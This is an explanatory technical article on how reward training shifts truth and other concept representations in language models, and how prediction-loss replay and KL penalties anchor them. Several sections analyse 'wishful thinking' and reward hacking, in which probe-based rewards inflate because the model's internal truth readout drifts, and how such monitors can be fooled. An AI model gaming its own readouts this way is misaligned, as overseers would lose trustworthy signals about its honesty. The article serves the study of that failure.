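# Prediction Losses and KL Penalties as Anchors for Concept Representations in Reinforcement Learning

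## Concepts inside a model and what reward training does to them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers first train it by next-token prediction on a huge body of text. They adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, so that it gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next. Then they usually train it on rewards. The model writes whole responses, some procedure scores them, and the training algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

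Between input and output, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations. Some patterns in these activations match concepts a person would recognize, such as whether a statement is true or whether a request is harmful. A concept representation is a pattern that encodes such a concept, often as a direction in the space of activations. Prediction training produces these representations. Reward training changes the same weights and can shift the representations, which complicates monitoring or rewarding a model based on concepts read from its activations.

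Developers have several anchors, meaning loss terms or design choices that should limit how much reward training changes a model. Perhaps the most natural is to keep training the model to predict. The reasoning is that the network learned a concept because it helped with prediction, so the concept should stay as long as the model is still trained to predict. That is plausible, but it depends on what "stay" means and on how the reward signal reaches the concept.

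### Why prediction training produces concepts

Researchers usually use a linear probe to read a concept from a model's activations. To build one for truth, a researcher runs sentences labeled true or false through the model and records the activations h at one layer. The researcher then fits a direction w and an offset b so that the score σ(w · h + b) is near 1 for true sentences and near 0 for false ones, where σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A probe is one kind of readout, a function that turns internal activity into a score for a concept. Linear probes are useful because they are simple. If a weighted sum can separate true sentences from false ones, the model has already done most of the computation needed to separate them.

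Language models develop a truth direction even though next-token training doesn't label sentences as true or false. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest that this happens because false statements tend to occur together. They checked for this clustering in news articles in which annotators had marked whether each reported event really happened. About 2 percent of the mentions were certainly false, and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if they were independent. A model can therefore predict the rest of a text better if it tracks whether the text has been reliable so far.

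To isolate the effect, they built a tiny artificial world. Every training example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute (France's capital, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British). With probability ρ both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random. By the time the model has to predict the fourth token, it has seen whether the first attribute matched its subject, and that all but settles whether the fourth will be the correct attribute or a random draw. A model that uses this hidden true-or-false bit lowers its loss on the fourth token. When there are very many possible attributes, the saving approaches the binary entropy of ρ:

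H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The entropy of a true-or-false label is 1 bit when half the examples are true, 0.72 bits when 80 percent are, and 0.08 bits when 99 percent are.

Small networks trained on such data first memorize the facts and only later form a direction that separates true from false. Ravfogel and colleagues traced the mechanism in a one-layer network. The network retrieves the attribute it has stored for the subject and subtracts the attribute given in the text. When the two match, they cancel, which leaves a shorter activation vector. A normalization step then scales up what remains, making the prediction for the fourth token sharp. After a false first statement, nothing cancels and the prediction is flatter. A concept representation's predictive role is the use the model makes of it when predicting. Here, the truth representation's role is to set the confidence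 of the next prediction.

In this account, "truth" means only agreement with what the training data usually pair with a subject, so a widespread misconception would count as true. The concept also depends on training data in which it helps prediction. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained on true sequences only, the truth direction still appeared if attention was fixed in advance. When the network could also learn where to attend, it soon attended only to the current token, and information about the first statement was no longer available at the point where the network makes its prediction. A prediction loss used as an anchor has the same limit, because it can support a concept only as much as the concept helps predict the text in the training mix.

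### Wishful thinking

In the standard form of reward training, described in Lambert's *Lecture 10* from a course on post-training, developers train a model to maximize the expected reward of its own responses. They often add a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a frozen reference model. Training starts from the base model, which here means the model just before this reward training, whatever training it had earlier. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores each response by running tests or comparing the answer with a known one, so the score for a given response does not depend on anything inside the model.

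Many things people want from a model have no such program. Checking every claim in a long biography takes a strong model with web search, and Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Features as Rewards* that this would cost about $344,000 for 300 training steps. They instead fitted probes to the activations of Google's Gemma 3 12B to estimate whether a claim was false and whether a correction had fixed it. Computing the rewards this way cost about $3,800. Because the savings are so large, rewards read from a model's own representation of truth are likely to become more common.

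Such a score can rise because the model writes truer sentences, or because its truth representation shifts until the same false sentences score as true.

Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Is RL involved in sensory processing?*, called the second outcome wishful thinking. Byrnes, who writes about AI that would learn the way brains do, gives the example of a report card. Finding straight A's on it is rewarding, but the reward depends on the parts of the cortex that read the card. If reward trained those parts, misreading the card as straight A's would be rewarded as much as earning them. Byrnes says this failure occurs when the reward depends in part on the outputs of a world model and the learning rule also updates that world model to maximize the reward. To avoid it, prediction error should train the world model, and reward should train only the part that chooses thoughts and actions. Byrnes says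 that Yann LeCun and Jeff Hawkins, among others, hold the same view of low-level vision in the brain.

A second post, *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), illustrates the danger with a man named Ned, whose entire brain learns by backpropagation from bad experiences. Ned goes camping, hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. The resulting update makes camping less appealing, as it should, but it also makes Ned less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling and less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. Byrnes takes his solution from Abram Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019), which, in Byrnes's summary, divides a learner into an "instrumental" part that reward trains and an "epistemic" part that reward must never train.

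Among the readers who objected to the first post, one cited DeepMind's Atari players, networks that learned to see from the game score alone, with gradients running down to the first visual layer. Byrnes answered that the emulator computes that score, so misperception cannot raise it. The same reader thought an internally generated reward would work too, since updates that are roughly right still improve perception on average. Byrnes replied that an Atari agent with delusions falls into the snake pit and starts again with better weights, while an animal gets no second try. This concedes that reward can correct perception where outside consequences punish a delusion often enough. Those consequences are absent when the reward comes only from a probe on the model's own activations.

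Another reader observed that experts literally learn to see differently, so reward must shape perception somehow. Byrnes agreed that it does, but indirectly, because reward directs attention and perception learns faster from its prediction errors about whatever is being attended to.

Byrnes later added a warning to the first post that readers should not assume continued agreement with all of it, and narrowed the claim to low-level sensory processing. The proposal was also stricter than the anchor it is now used to support, because Byrnes and Demski keep reward out of the world model altogether. An ordinary language model uses the same weights to predict text and choose words, so when developers combine prediction and reward training, both gradients change the same representation. The prediction gradient then has to outweigh the reward gradient, which did not affect the world model in the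 original design. Prediction training alone does not keep concepts fixed either, since a model that keeps learning about the world may reorganize its concepts after someone has fitted a readout to them.

### The two parts of the reward gradient

A little calculus locates the point where wishful thinking enters. Write p_θ(y) for the probability that a model with weights θ gives to the response y, leaving the prompt out of the notation, and r_θ(y) for the score. The subscript on r matters. The score comes from the model's own activations, so it depends on the weights as well. The expected reward is

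J(θ) = Σ_y p_θ(y) r_θ(y)

and the product rule gives

∇J(θ) = Σ_y r_θ(y) ∇p_θ(y) + Σ_y p_θ(y) ∇r_θ(y).

Since ∇p = p ∇log p, both sums are averages over responses that the model writes:

∇J(θ) = E[ r_θ(y) ∇log p_θ(y) ] + E[ ∇r_θ(y) ].

The first part, reward times the gradient of log-probability, makes high-scoring responses more likely. The second part is the gradient of the readout. For a linear probe with fixed w and b, it equals the average of r(1 − r) ∇(w · h_θ(y)), which pushes the activations along the probe's direction whether or not the text is good.

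Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, and the probe gives 0.9 to the correct answer and 0.2 to the wrong one. The expected score is 0.55. If the share of correct answers rises to 90 percent, the expected score rises to 0.83. It also rises to 0.83 if the answers stay the same but the activations change until the probe gives the wrong answer 0.76.

Standard policy-gradient training keeps only the first part of the gradient. The software scores a finished response, treats the score as a constant and does not differentiate through it. For an outside reward such as a unit test, this changes nothing because the second part is zero. For a reward from a probe on the model being trained, it removes the direct push toward inflated scores. Concept representations still move, because the weights that determine p_θ also compute h_θ, but only as a side effect of changed behavior.

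Dropping the second part deals with Ned's misclassifying the spider, but he can still keep his eyes shut, because that is an action and belongs to the first part. The counterpart in a language model is a response that gives the probe little to flag, for instance one with fewer checkable claims. Prasad and colleagues looked for this and did not find it in their trained model, whose responses contained 63.4 claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training.

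The second part can also come back through ordinary engineering. A developer might save several versions of a model during training, score each with a probe on that version's own activations, and keep the one with the highest score. This selects on J(θ) as a whole, including any inflation in the scores.

### Four tests for a concept that is still in place

Drift is any change in a representation from its state in the base model. Some drift is harmless. Decoupling is drift after which the readout no longer tracks the concept, and detecting it takes more than one measurement.

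Old-probe accuracy takes the least work to measure. A researcher fits a probe on the base model, applies it unchanged to the trained model and counts how often it still sorts labeled sentences correctly. For fresh-probe accuracy, the researcher fits a new probe on the trained model's activations, which shows whether the information is still there in any simple form. Neither measurement shows that the model uses the information. To test that, the researcher adds to the activations along the concept's direction, or removes that component, and checks whether the output changes as expected for that concept. The last measurement, contribution to prediction, is the rise in next-token loss on ordinary text when the researcher replaces the representation with an uninformative average, and it directly measures how much the representation helps the model predict text.

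These can disagree, as the four-token world shows. Suppose half the examples are true, and the base model stores the truth of the first statement as +1 or −1 in a single coordinate, which the output layer uses to predict the fourth token. Consider three models that reward training might produce.

In the first case, the old coordinate is +1 for every sentence, and the truth bit has moved to another coordinate, where the output layer now reads it. In the second, the old coordinate still carries the truth bit, but the output layer does not use it. In the third, the output layer uses the bit when a user asks whether a statement is true, but not when the model predicts ordinary text.

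| Model | Old probe | Fresh probe | Intervention | Contribution to prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 100% | Changes the model's confidence | 1 bit |
| Truth bit moved | 50% | 100% | Works only along the new coordinate | 1 bit |
| Truth bit ignored | 100% | 100% | No effect | 0 bits |
| Truth bit used only for answers | 100% | 100% | Changes answers, leaves text prediction alone | 0 bits |

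The probe accuracies are for a balanced set of true and false sentences. The last column assumes that a model that loses the bit makes the best guess possible without it.

A developer who ran only the old probe would flag the model whose truth bit has moved and miss the model that ignores its truth bit, which is the more vulnerable of the two. In the first model, the concept works as before and a new probe can read it. The second passes both probe tests, but its prediction loss no longer depends on the truth coordinate. Further reward training could therefore push that coordinate anywhere without raising the loss, and a prediction anchor would not hold it in place. Language models' predictions can disagree with the truth encoding in their activations even without reward training, as earlier work cited by Ravfogel and colleagues found.

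Papers on reward training often report something close to the first test. After 360 steps of reward training, Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on the trained model's activations instead of the base model's, and used the scores to pick the best of 32 candidate corrections. The switch hardly changed the share of false claims that the model fixed or retracted. This suggests that the old probes still worked on the trained model, though the evidence is limited. The comparison used a single training run, and picking the best candidate depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not have detected a uniform rise in them. During training, the rewards also came from a frozen copy of the base model, so the second part of the gradient was absent.

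## When an added loss holds a concept in place and when it only slows its drift

After reward training, an old-probe check like the one Prasad and colleagues ran can find a representation near its starting point either because something has stopped it or because the run was too short for it to get far. A toy model with one moving coordinate is enough to tell these cases apart, and it also shows three ways an anchor can fail. The model is only illustrative, and its numbers don't come from any real network.

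### A push and a spring

Let z be the distance that a concept coordinate has moved from its value in the base model. The reward pushes z upward with constant strength a. The prediction loss is lowest at z = 0 and rises by (h/2)z² as z moves away, where h is the curvature of the loss along this coordinate. (In the previous section h stood for activations. Here it is a single number.) The anchor's weight c sets how much the prediction loss counts against the reward. Training then maximizes

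az − (ch/2)z²

The slope of this expression is a − chz, which reaches zero at

z* = a/(ch)

There the pull of the prediction loss balances the push of the reward, and z stops moving. With learning rate η, each step of gradient ascent adds η(a − chz) to z, so after t steps

z = z* (1 − (1 − ηch)^t)

The coordinate covers about 63 percent of the distance to z* in the first 1/(ηch) steps, which is the time constant.

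If a = 1, h = 2 and η = 0.01, z settles at 5 with a time constant of 500 steps when c = 0.1, and at 0.5 with a time constant of 50 steps when c = 1.

| Steps | z with no anchor | z with c = 0.1 | z with c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 500 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 0.50 |
| 2,500 | 25 | 5.0 | 0.50 |

Whether a displacement of 5 is a problem depends on the readout. Suppose true sentences sit 1 unit above the probe's threshold and false ones 1 unit below, and drift moves them all up equally. At z = 0.5 the old probe still classifies every sentence correctly, but beyond z = 1 it labels them all true. Without an anchor, z reaches 1 in 100 steps. With c = 0.1 it takes 112, so the weak anchor delays the probe's failure by only 12 steps, even though it eventually stops the drift. Keeping z below 1 requires c to be above a/h, which is 0.5 here.

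A spring exerts no force until something stretches it, so z starts at the same speed in all three columns. After 50 steps the weak anchor has made almost no difference, so a researcher who stopped there could not tell whether it would ever hold z in place.

The spring comparison goes back to *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016), which aimed to train one network on several tasks in sequence. While the network learns a new task, the method adds a penalty (λ/2)F_i(θ_i − θ*_i)² for each weight, where θ*_i is the weight's value after the old task and F_i estimates how much the old task depends on it. On a series of scrambled-digit tasks, equally stiff springs on all weights preserved much of the old skill but kept the network from learning the new task properly. Scaling the springs by F_i let the network keep the old skill and learn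 the new task. With a prediction loss as the anchor, nobody has to set the stiffness of each spring, because h is already large where prediction depends heavily on a coordinate, but h is also small where prediction hardly depends on one.

### How much prediction needs the concept

A language model gives every token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. A small change to an activation changes the logits, and the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is about half the variance of those logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. So h is this variance for a one-unit move in z.

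Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, gives the example of a sentence about pouring milk into something, where "cup" and "glass" are both plausible next words. If the model splits its probability evenly between them, raising one logit by ε and lowering the other by ε increases the loss by ε²/2, so h is 1. Raising both by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. If earlier text made "cup" 99 percent likely and "glass" 1 percent likely, h would be 4 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.04, and the same anchor would let z move 25 times as far. A prediction loss therefore protects a concept mainly on text where the concept helps the model choose between plausible next tokens.

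Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, worked out the same cost for activations in the middle of a network. A small displacement δ changes the prediction by a KL divergence of about

½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

Here J describes how a small change at that layer affects the last layer, and H is the covariance of the tokens' output vectors under the current prediction. The curvature along a unit vector v is h = vᵀGv. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768-dimensional activations, the first few hundred eigenvalues of G fell by more than six orders of magnitude. The median effective rank, roughly the number of directions with substantial curvature, was between 2 and 17 percent of the dimensions, depending on the layer. In the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, it was below 0.2 percent, or about eight of 4,096 directions, though the approximation for these larger models kept only 50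 directions.

So in any single context, most directions have an h close to zero. If h is exactly zero, the anchor's weight c drops out of the equation, and z grows as if there were no anchor.

A very small h is nearly as bad. With h = 0.0002 and c = 1, z would eventually settle at 5,000, but the time constant is 500,000 steps. After 2,500 steps z is about 25, the same as without an anchor, and the prediction loss has risen by only 0.06. The loss rises by 0.25 in the run where the anchor works, with h = 2 and c = 1, so a smaller rise in prediction loss can accompany far more drift.

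Some features that researchers can read from a model may not help predict the next token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) defines such a feature as one that an optimal predictor of that token need not compute, such as the positions of board-game pieces that don't affect which moves are possible next. The feature may still help predict later tokens, in which case the loss over a whole text would constrain it even though the matrix G for the next token would not.

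The choice of texts matters too, because h is the average curvature along z over the texts in the prediction loss. Suppose the curvature is 2 on 1 percent of the texts and zero on the rest. Then h is 0.02, so with c = 1, z settles at 50 with a time constant of 5,000 steps. If the developer makes those texts half of the mix, h rises to 1 and z settles at 1.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found this kind of dilution in a network's weights. A memorized example makes the loss curve sharply in some direction, but that direction differs between examples, so each direction looks flat when curvature is averaged over many of them. They estimated average curvature in OLMo-2 7B from about 20 million tokens and removed the flattest components of some weight matrices. The model got worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic,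 but it could still reason logically and answer from text in the prompt. The experiment involved no reward training, but it suggests that prediction loss on general text only weakly protects knowledge of particular facts, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use that loss to anchor a truth probe.

A direction that barely moves the logits may not be flat, because it can still affect the model's predictions. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) discusses a part of activation space that barely moves the logits and that earlier work had described as having little direct effect on prediction. Some features there clearly influenced how spread out the model's predictions were. Xu tested the 5 percent of final-layer directions that move the logits least, in ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. Replacing the activations along these directions with their average moved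 the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but on average it changed the predictions several times as much. These directions carry much of the difference between the leading candidates for the next token. A tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess loss. A developer estimating h therefore has to measure changes in the predictions themselves, on enough text to include the rare cases where a direction matters.

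### A score that rises through another coordinate

The probe's score can keep drifting even when an anchor holds the concept in place. Suppose the probe computes z + 0.1u, where u is a coordinate that prediction doesn't use. With h = 2 and c = 1, z settles at 0.5 as before. But the reward also pushes u with strength 0.1, and nothing opposes this push, so each step adds 0.001 to u and 0.0001 to the score. After 5,000 steps, u contributes as much to the score as z does, the total shift reaches 1, and from then on the old probe labels every sentence true.

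With the anchor, the model still uses z to predict the concept's consequences. The original readout failed because it also depended on u, which prediction doesn't constrain. A new probe could leave u out.

With many coordinates, let q be the direction in activation space along which the score rises fastest. Training now maximizes a q·δ − (c/2)δᵀGδ. Along an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue g_i, where q has component q_i, the activations settle at a displacement of

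δ_i = a q_i/(c g_i)

which adds q_i²/g_i to the score when a and c are both 1. Give z a probe weight of 1 and a curvature of 2, and give u a weight of 0.1 and a curvature of 0.0002. In the long run z adds 0.5 to the score and u adds 50. About 1 percent of the probe's squared weight ends up providing 99 percent of the increase, although at this learning rate it takes hundreds of thousands of steps.

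The same formula appears in research on steering, which means changing a model's behavior by altering its activations while it runs. Wang and colleagues looked for the displacement that raises a concept score by a given amount while changing the predictions least, and proved that it lies along G⁻¹q (or its generalization when G has no inverse). *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for the final layer that doesn't rely on small displacements. Neither method involves training, but training with a reward on a probe and a penalty on changed predictions poses the same problem. The formula therefore also predicts the direction in which such training would push the activations.

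How much room this leaves depends on the concept. When Wang and colleagues steered along G⁻¹q instead of q, the disturbance to unrelated predictions fell by a median factor of only 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 in Llama and 2.5 in Qwen. But their concepts were verb forms such as "run" and "runs", and they measured success by the probabilities of those tokens, which can't rise unless the predictions change. A truth probe on a middle layer isn't scored on output probabilities, so it probably leaves more room.

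Ordinary reward training seems to favor flat directions, at least in the weights. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after RLVR. The weights that changed overlapped less than chance would predict with "principal" weights, which the paper uses as a proxy for high curvature. The researchers also rotated and reordered the weights in selected layers of one model before training it. In those layers, the updates overlapped with those from an unmodified run no more than chance would predict, so the structure left by pretraining evidently influences where updates fall. These rewards came from outside the model, so the study can't show whether training on a probe's score would also favor flat directions.

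### A reference that moves

Some developers who use a KL penalty periodically replace its reference model with the current model. In the toy model, each replacement moves the spring's fixed end to the current value of z, so the spring goes slack and z can drift by about another a/(ch).

With c = 1 and the reference reset to the current z every 200 steps, z reaches 4.9 after 2,000 steps, compared with 0.5 under a fixed reference. With a reset every 10 steps, it reaches 18.3, close to the 20 it would reach with no anchor. Resetting after every step removes the anchor, because z then starts each step at the reference, where the anchor exerts no pull.

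Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derived the equivalent result for whole output distributions. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

(reference probability) × exp(reward/β)

If that policy becomes the next reference, the exponents add, so k rounds of this are equivalent to one round with a fixed reference and a penalty of β/k. The toy model gives the same result, because k displacements of a/(ch) equal one displacement of a/((c/k)h).

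Ackermann and colleagues tested this by training Pythia 1B, a small language model, to write summaries. One run used a penalty of 0.3 with a reset every 200 steps, and the other used 0.06 with a fixed reference. After about 1,200 steps, the two earned roughly similar scores from the reward model used in training, as the derivation predicts. But a separate reward model, which stood in for true quality, rated the run with resets much higher. They attribute this to the path of training, because each long round between resets lets the model settle where small changes to its weights barely affect the reward, and the training reward is more accurate there. So resets can improve a model even though they let it move further from its starting point. The experiment also shows that the penalty strength and the number of resets don't fully determine the final model, and they may well not determine its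 concept representations.

Developers reset the reference because the anchor slows learning. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the KL term came to dominate the loss during long training and the updates shrank, as they do in the toy model when z nears its resting point. Resetting the reference let the model keep improving. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also resets the reference, at regular intervals, so that the anchor follows the model's progress. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the baseline method penalizes divergence from a recent snapshot of the model, the one that generated the current batch of responses. Without this penalty, training collapsed when rewards were sparse.

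These moving penalties stabilize training, but they don't limit the total distance from the base model. Neither does the built-in limit that Zhu and colleagues describe, which keeps each update close to the current model even without an explicit penalty. In the toy model, 2,500 steps of 0.01 add up to 25. Prediction loss on a fixed body of text doesn't have this problem, because the text stays the same however far the model has moved.

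### Where the toy model stops being a guide

The push from a real reward varies in strength. A probe score between 0 and 1 flattens out near the top, so its push fades as the score rises. If the score starts at 0.5 and there is no anchor, z reaches about 3 after 2,500 steps and 5.5 after 25,000. The drift becomes much slower but continues without limit. However, *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) found that weights move along nearly straight paths during RLVR, which is consistent with a fairly steady push, at least for weights and outside rewards.

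The quadratic loss is an approximation for small displacements, so a loss that is flat at z = 0 can still curve upward further out. If it rose by z⁴/2 instead of z², then with a = c = 1 the coordinate would settle at about 0.8, even though h is zero at the start. Estimates of zero curvature can also be wrong. Kirkpatrick and colleagues added noise to the weights of a network that played the Atari game Breakout, but only in directions they had estimated to be irrelevant. The network's score dropped, when it should have stayed the same if the estimate was right.

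The curvature h can also change during training. If the model starts to predict from another coordinate, as some trained models do, h falls toward zero along the old one, and the added loss no longer holds the concept in place there.

The most important assumption is that the reward acts directly on the representation, through the second part of its gradient. Under standard policy-gradient training, which drops that part, the push on z could be weak, reverse direction or stop once the behavior settles. If each step were equally likely to push z up or down, z would typically be about 0.5 from its starting point after 2,500 unanchored steps, instead of 25. It would take around 250,000 steps to move 5 away.

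## Mixing next-token prediction into reward training

Developers can build the toy model's anchor directly by keeping a supply of ordinary text and training a language model to predict some of it at every step of reward training. This is called replay, and the weight on the text loss plays the role of c. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known version, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a form of GPT-3 that follows instructions. The paper is still useful, although GPT-3 is long out of date, because it reports the anchor's weight, drawbacks and failures in detail.

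### One round of training

OpenAI's team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that contractors had written, with 10 percent pretraining text mixed in. Contractors also ranked responses, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. The team then trained the fine-tuned model to score well on the reward model, using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. They named the version that also trained on pretraining text during this stage PPO-ptx.

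1. The model writes responses to 512 customer prompts. The reward model scores them, and the software subtracts a KL penalty for moving away from the supervised model.
2. The software splits the responses into eight minibatches of 64 and computes the PPO gradient for one of them.
3. It draws random passages from GPT-3's pretraining data, eight for every response, and computes the gradient that would make them more probable.
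4. It multiplies the text gradient by a fixed coefficient, adds it to the PPO gradient and updates the weights, then moves on to the next minibatch.

In symbols, training maximizes

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(t) ]

The first average runs over customer prompts x and the model's own responses y, and the second over pretraining passages t. Here r is the reward model's score, π is the model in training and π₀ is the supervised model. OpenAI set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. Reward and prediction are on different scales, so the large γ doesn't mean that prediction counted 28 times as much.

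Unlike the KL term, the text term has no reference model, so replay pulls the model toward whatever predicts the text best, even if that differs from the base model. This difference did not appear in the toy model because it assumed that the base model exactly minimized the prediction loss.

### What the added text repaired

Without the text term, reward training lowered GPT-3's scores on several public tests. SQuAD and DROP ask questions about a passage, and HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description. These are the scores of the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included worked examples:

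| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (overlap with the correct answer) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (overlap with the correct answer) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU, a translation score) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (percent correct) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Replay recovered all of the performance lost on SQuAD and about three quarters of that lost on DROP, and contractors liked the responses about as much as before. Without worked examples, the recovery was less consistent. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.5, PPO 13.1 and PPO-ptx 15.2. A separate model trained only on the contractors' answers scored 15.8, so most of the decline from GPT-3 probably came from learning to answer like the contractors, before reward training.

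Ouyang and colleagues also tried to restore the scores without pretraining text, by raising the KL coefficient on a 1.3-billion-parameter model to as high as 2.0, a hundred times the default. They used the original GPT-3 as the reference model. The SQuAD and DROP scores never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. Replay with a γ of 20 or more restored both scores with a much smaller drop in reward.

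The likely reason is that the two terms are computed on different text. The KL penalty compares the two models only on responses to customer prompts. Among the prompts OpenAI had collected for its reward model, only 2.6 percent asked for an answer from a supplied text, which is what SQuAD and DROP test. A model can therefore stay close to its reference on requests for stories and advice and still get worse at reading comprehension. It can also keep predicting pretraining text well and get worse at answering customers, since that text contains little information about how to answer them. Even with pretraining text mixed into training, contractors rated the models poorly when the KL coefficient β was 0 and when it was 2, and the best setting was still around 0.01 or 0.02.

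A longer training run helps show whether replay prevents a decline in performance or only slows it. The team doubled the default run of 256,000 responses for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, and its SQuAD and DROP scores started above GPT-3's but ended slightly below them. The decline was small and might have levelled off later, but it is hard to say that replay kept the scores steady.

In the second, they varied the amount of text and kept γ fixed. With four passages per response instead of eight, the loss on pretraining text often rose throughout the run. The average gradient from the text was the same, but fewer passages give a noisier estimate of it, and a coefficient of 27.8 multiplies the noise too. The toy model has no noise, so it can't show this failure. With 32 passages per response, early tests gave better human ratings, but training took several times as long. The team settled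 on eight passages, which already doubled the training time compared with no replay.

### Training in sequence or together

Developers often run supervised training and direct preference optimization (DPO) one after the other. DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Its loss includes a comparison with a reference model, which acts much like a KL penalty, but it makes that comparison only on prompts in the preference data. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* that the penalty therefore can't prevent the model from forgetting what it learned from other data.

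The paper's theorem concerns the mixed loss

λ f_DPO + (1 − λ) f_SFT

where f_DPO is the preference loss, f_SFT is the supervised loss and λ is any weight between 0 and 1. It shows that for some datasets, training on one loss and then the other leaves the mixed loss above its minimum by a constant amount, however long each stage lasts. In a small illustration, the paper shows this happening even though some weights are good for both losses. Training in sequence swings between the two optima and misses the region they share.

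The theorem doesn't fully support the argument, though. It shows that bad datasets exist, but not how common they are. It also assumes that supervised training follows preference training and has no KL term, so the proof shows what happens when a developer drops an objective altogether. The claim that a KL penalty fails depends on the reasoning about prompts, and OpenAI's sweep of the KL coefficient is better evidence for that claim. Finally, the proof treats the model as a softmax over fixed features, which matches training only the output layer. Concept representations in the middle of the network can't change in that setting, so the forgetting is purely behavioral.

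The proposed remedy is to choose one loss at random before each update, the preference loss with probability λ and the supervised loss otherwise. On average this optimizes the mixed loss, and it needs less memory than computing both gradients at once. On Llama-3-8B, this method and an adaptive variant beat sequential training by up to 3 percent on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, and by up to 31 percent in win rate on preference data. None of the experiments trained on a reward with newly generated responses, but the method does not depend on DPO.

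### Variants with other text

Few developers outside the large laboratories have the pretraining data of the model they start from. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a model built on LLaMA without access to LLaMA's pretraining data, so they replayed supervised examples instead. In *ChatGLM-RLHF*, Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) at Zhipu AI subtracted a KL penalty from the reward and also added a next-token loss on supervised data. They list the added loss among their practical lessons as a way to reduce shifts in capability.

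Using supervised data instead of web text for the prediction loss changes which concepts it protects. Instruction datasets contain prompts like those used in reward training, so the loss acts in contexts where the reward also acts. But these datasets cover far less of the world than web text does. The Safe RLHF model had learned to follow instructions from 52,000 examples, and replaying them does not help preserve a fact or concept that never appears in them.

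A next-token prediction loss can also be added to preference training. The DPO loss depends only on how much the probability ratio of the preferred response to the rejected one has changed relative to the reference model. Suppose both responses start at a probability of 10 percent, and training lowers the preferred one to 5 percent and the rejected one to 1 percent. The ratio rises from 1 to 5, so the loss falls even though the preferred response has become half as likely. Some developers therefore add the negative log-probability of the preferred response to the loss, which amounts to next-token prediction on a narrow set of texts already judged to be good.

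The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the same idea in a much larger model, with about a trillion parameters. K2's developers, Moonshot AI, added a "PTX loss" on hand-selected, high-quality samples to reward training so that the model would not forget this material or overfit to the tasks that had rewards. They write that the loss substantially improved generalization, but they report neither its weight nor a comparison without it. K2's other penalty measures distance from the policy that generated the current batch, so only the PTX loss has a fixed target.

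Moonshot's later revision of the training objective has no term for the text loss, but that doesn't show that Moonshot dropped the practice. K2's main formula had no such term either, because the report introduces the text loss in a separate paragraph.

### How much text

Most of the careful measurements of replay come from supervised fine-tuning, where it is the most widely adopted defense against forgetting, according to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026). *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that including just 1 percent pretraining text in the training mix significantly reduced forgetting, as measured by the loss on pretraining data. When that text came from a smaller pool, the pretraining loss was higher, and the model could overfit to the few passages it saw repeatedly. This is a reason to be cautious about small, hand-selected replay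 sets.

OpenAI's eight passages per response can't be compared directly with the 1 percent replay fraction. Writing and scoring a response takes much more compute than reading a passage, and a developer who multiplies the text gradient by a large coefficient needs more passages to keep the noise down. The amount of forgetting to prevent also differs. In the experiments of *RL's Razor* (2025), models trained on rewards reached high accuracy on a new task while losing earlier abilities much more slowly than models trained with supervision. A replay fraction tuned on supervised runs may therefore be too high or too low for reward training.

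Replay can also help with the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, pretrained models of 150 million parameters on web text and then fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. Some fine-tuning runs mixed web text back in, with the total number of steps fixed. To match the target-domain loss of the best replay fraction, fine-tuning without replay would have needed 1.87 times as much target data for instructions, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code, which the web text mostly excluded. When they put three quarters of the target data into pretraining, replay stopped helping.

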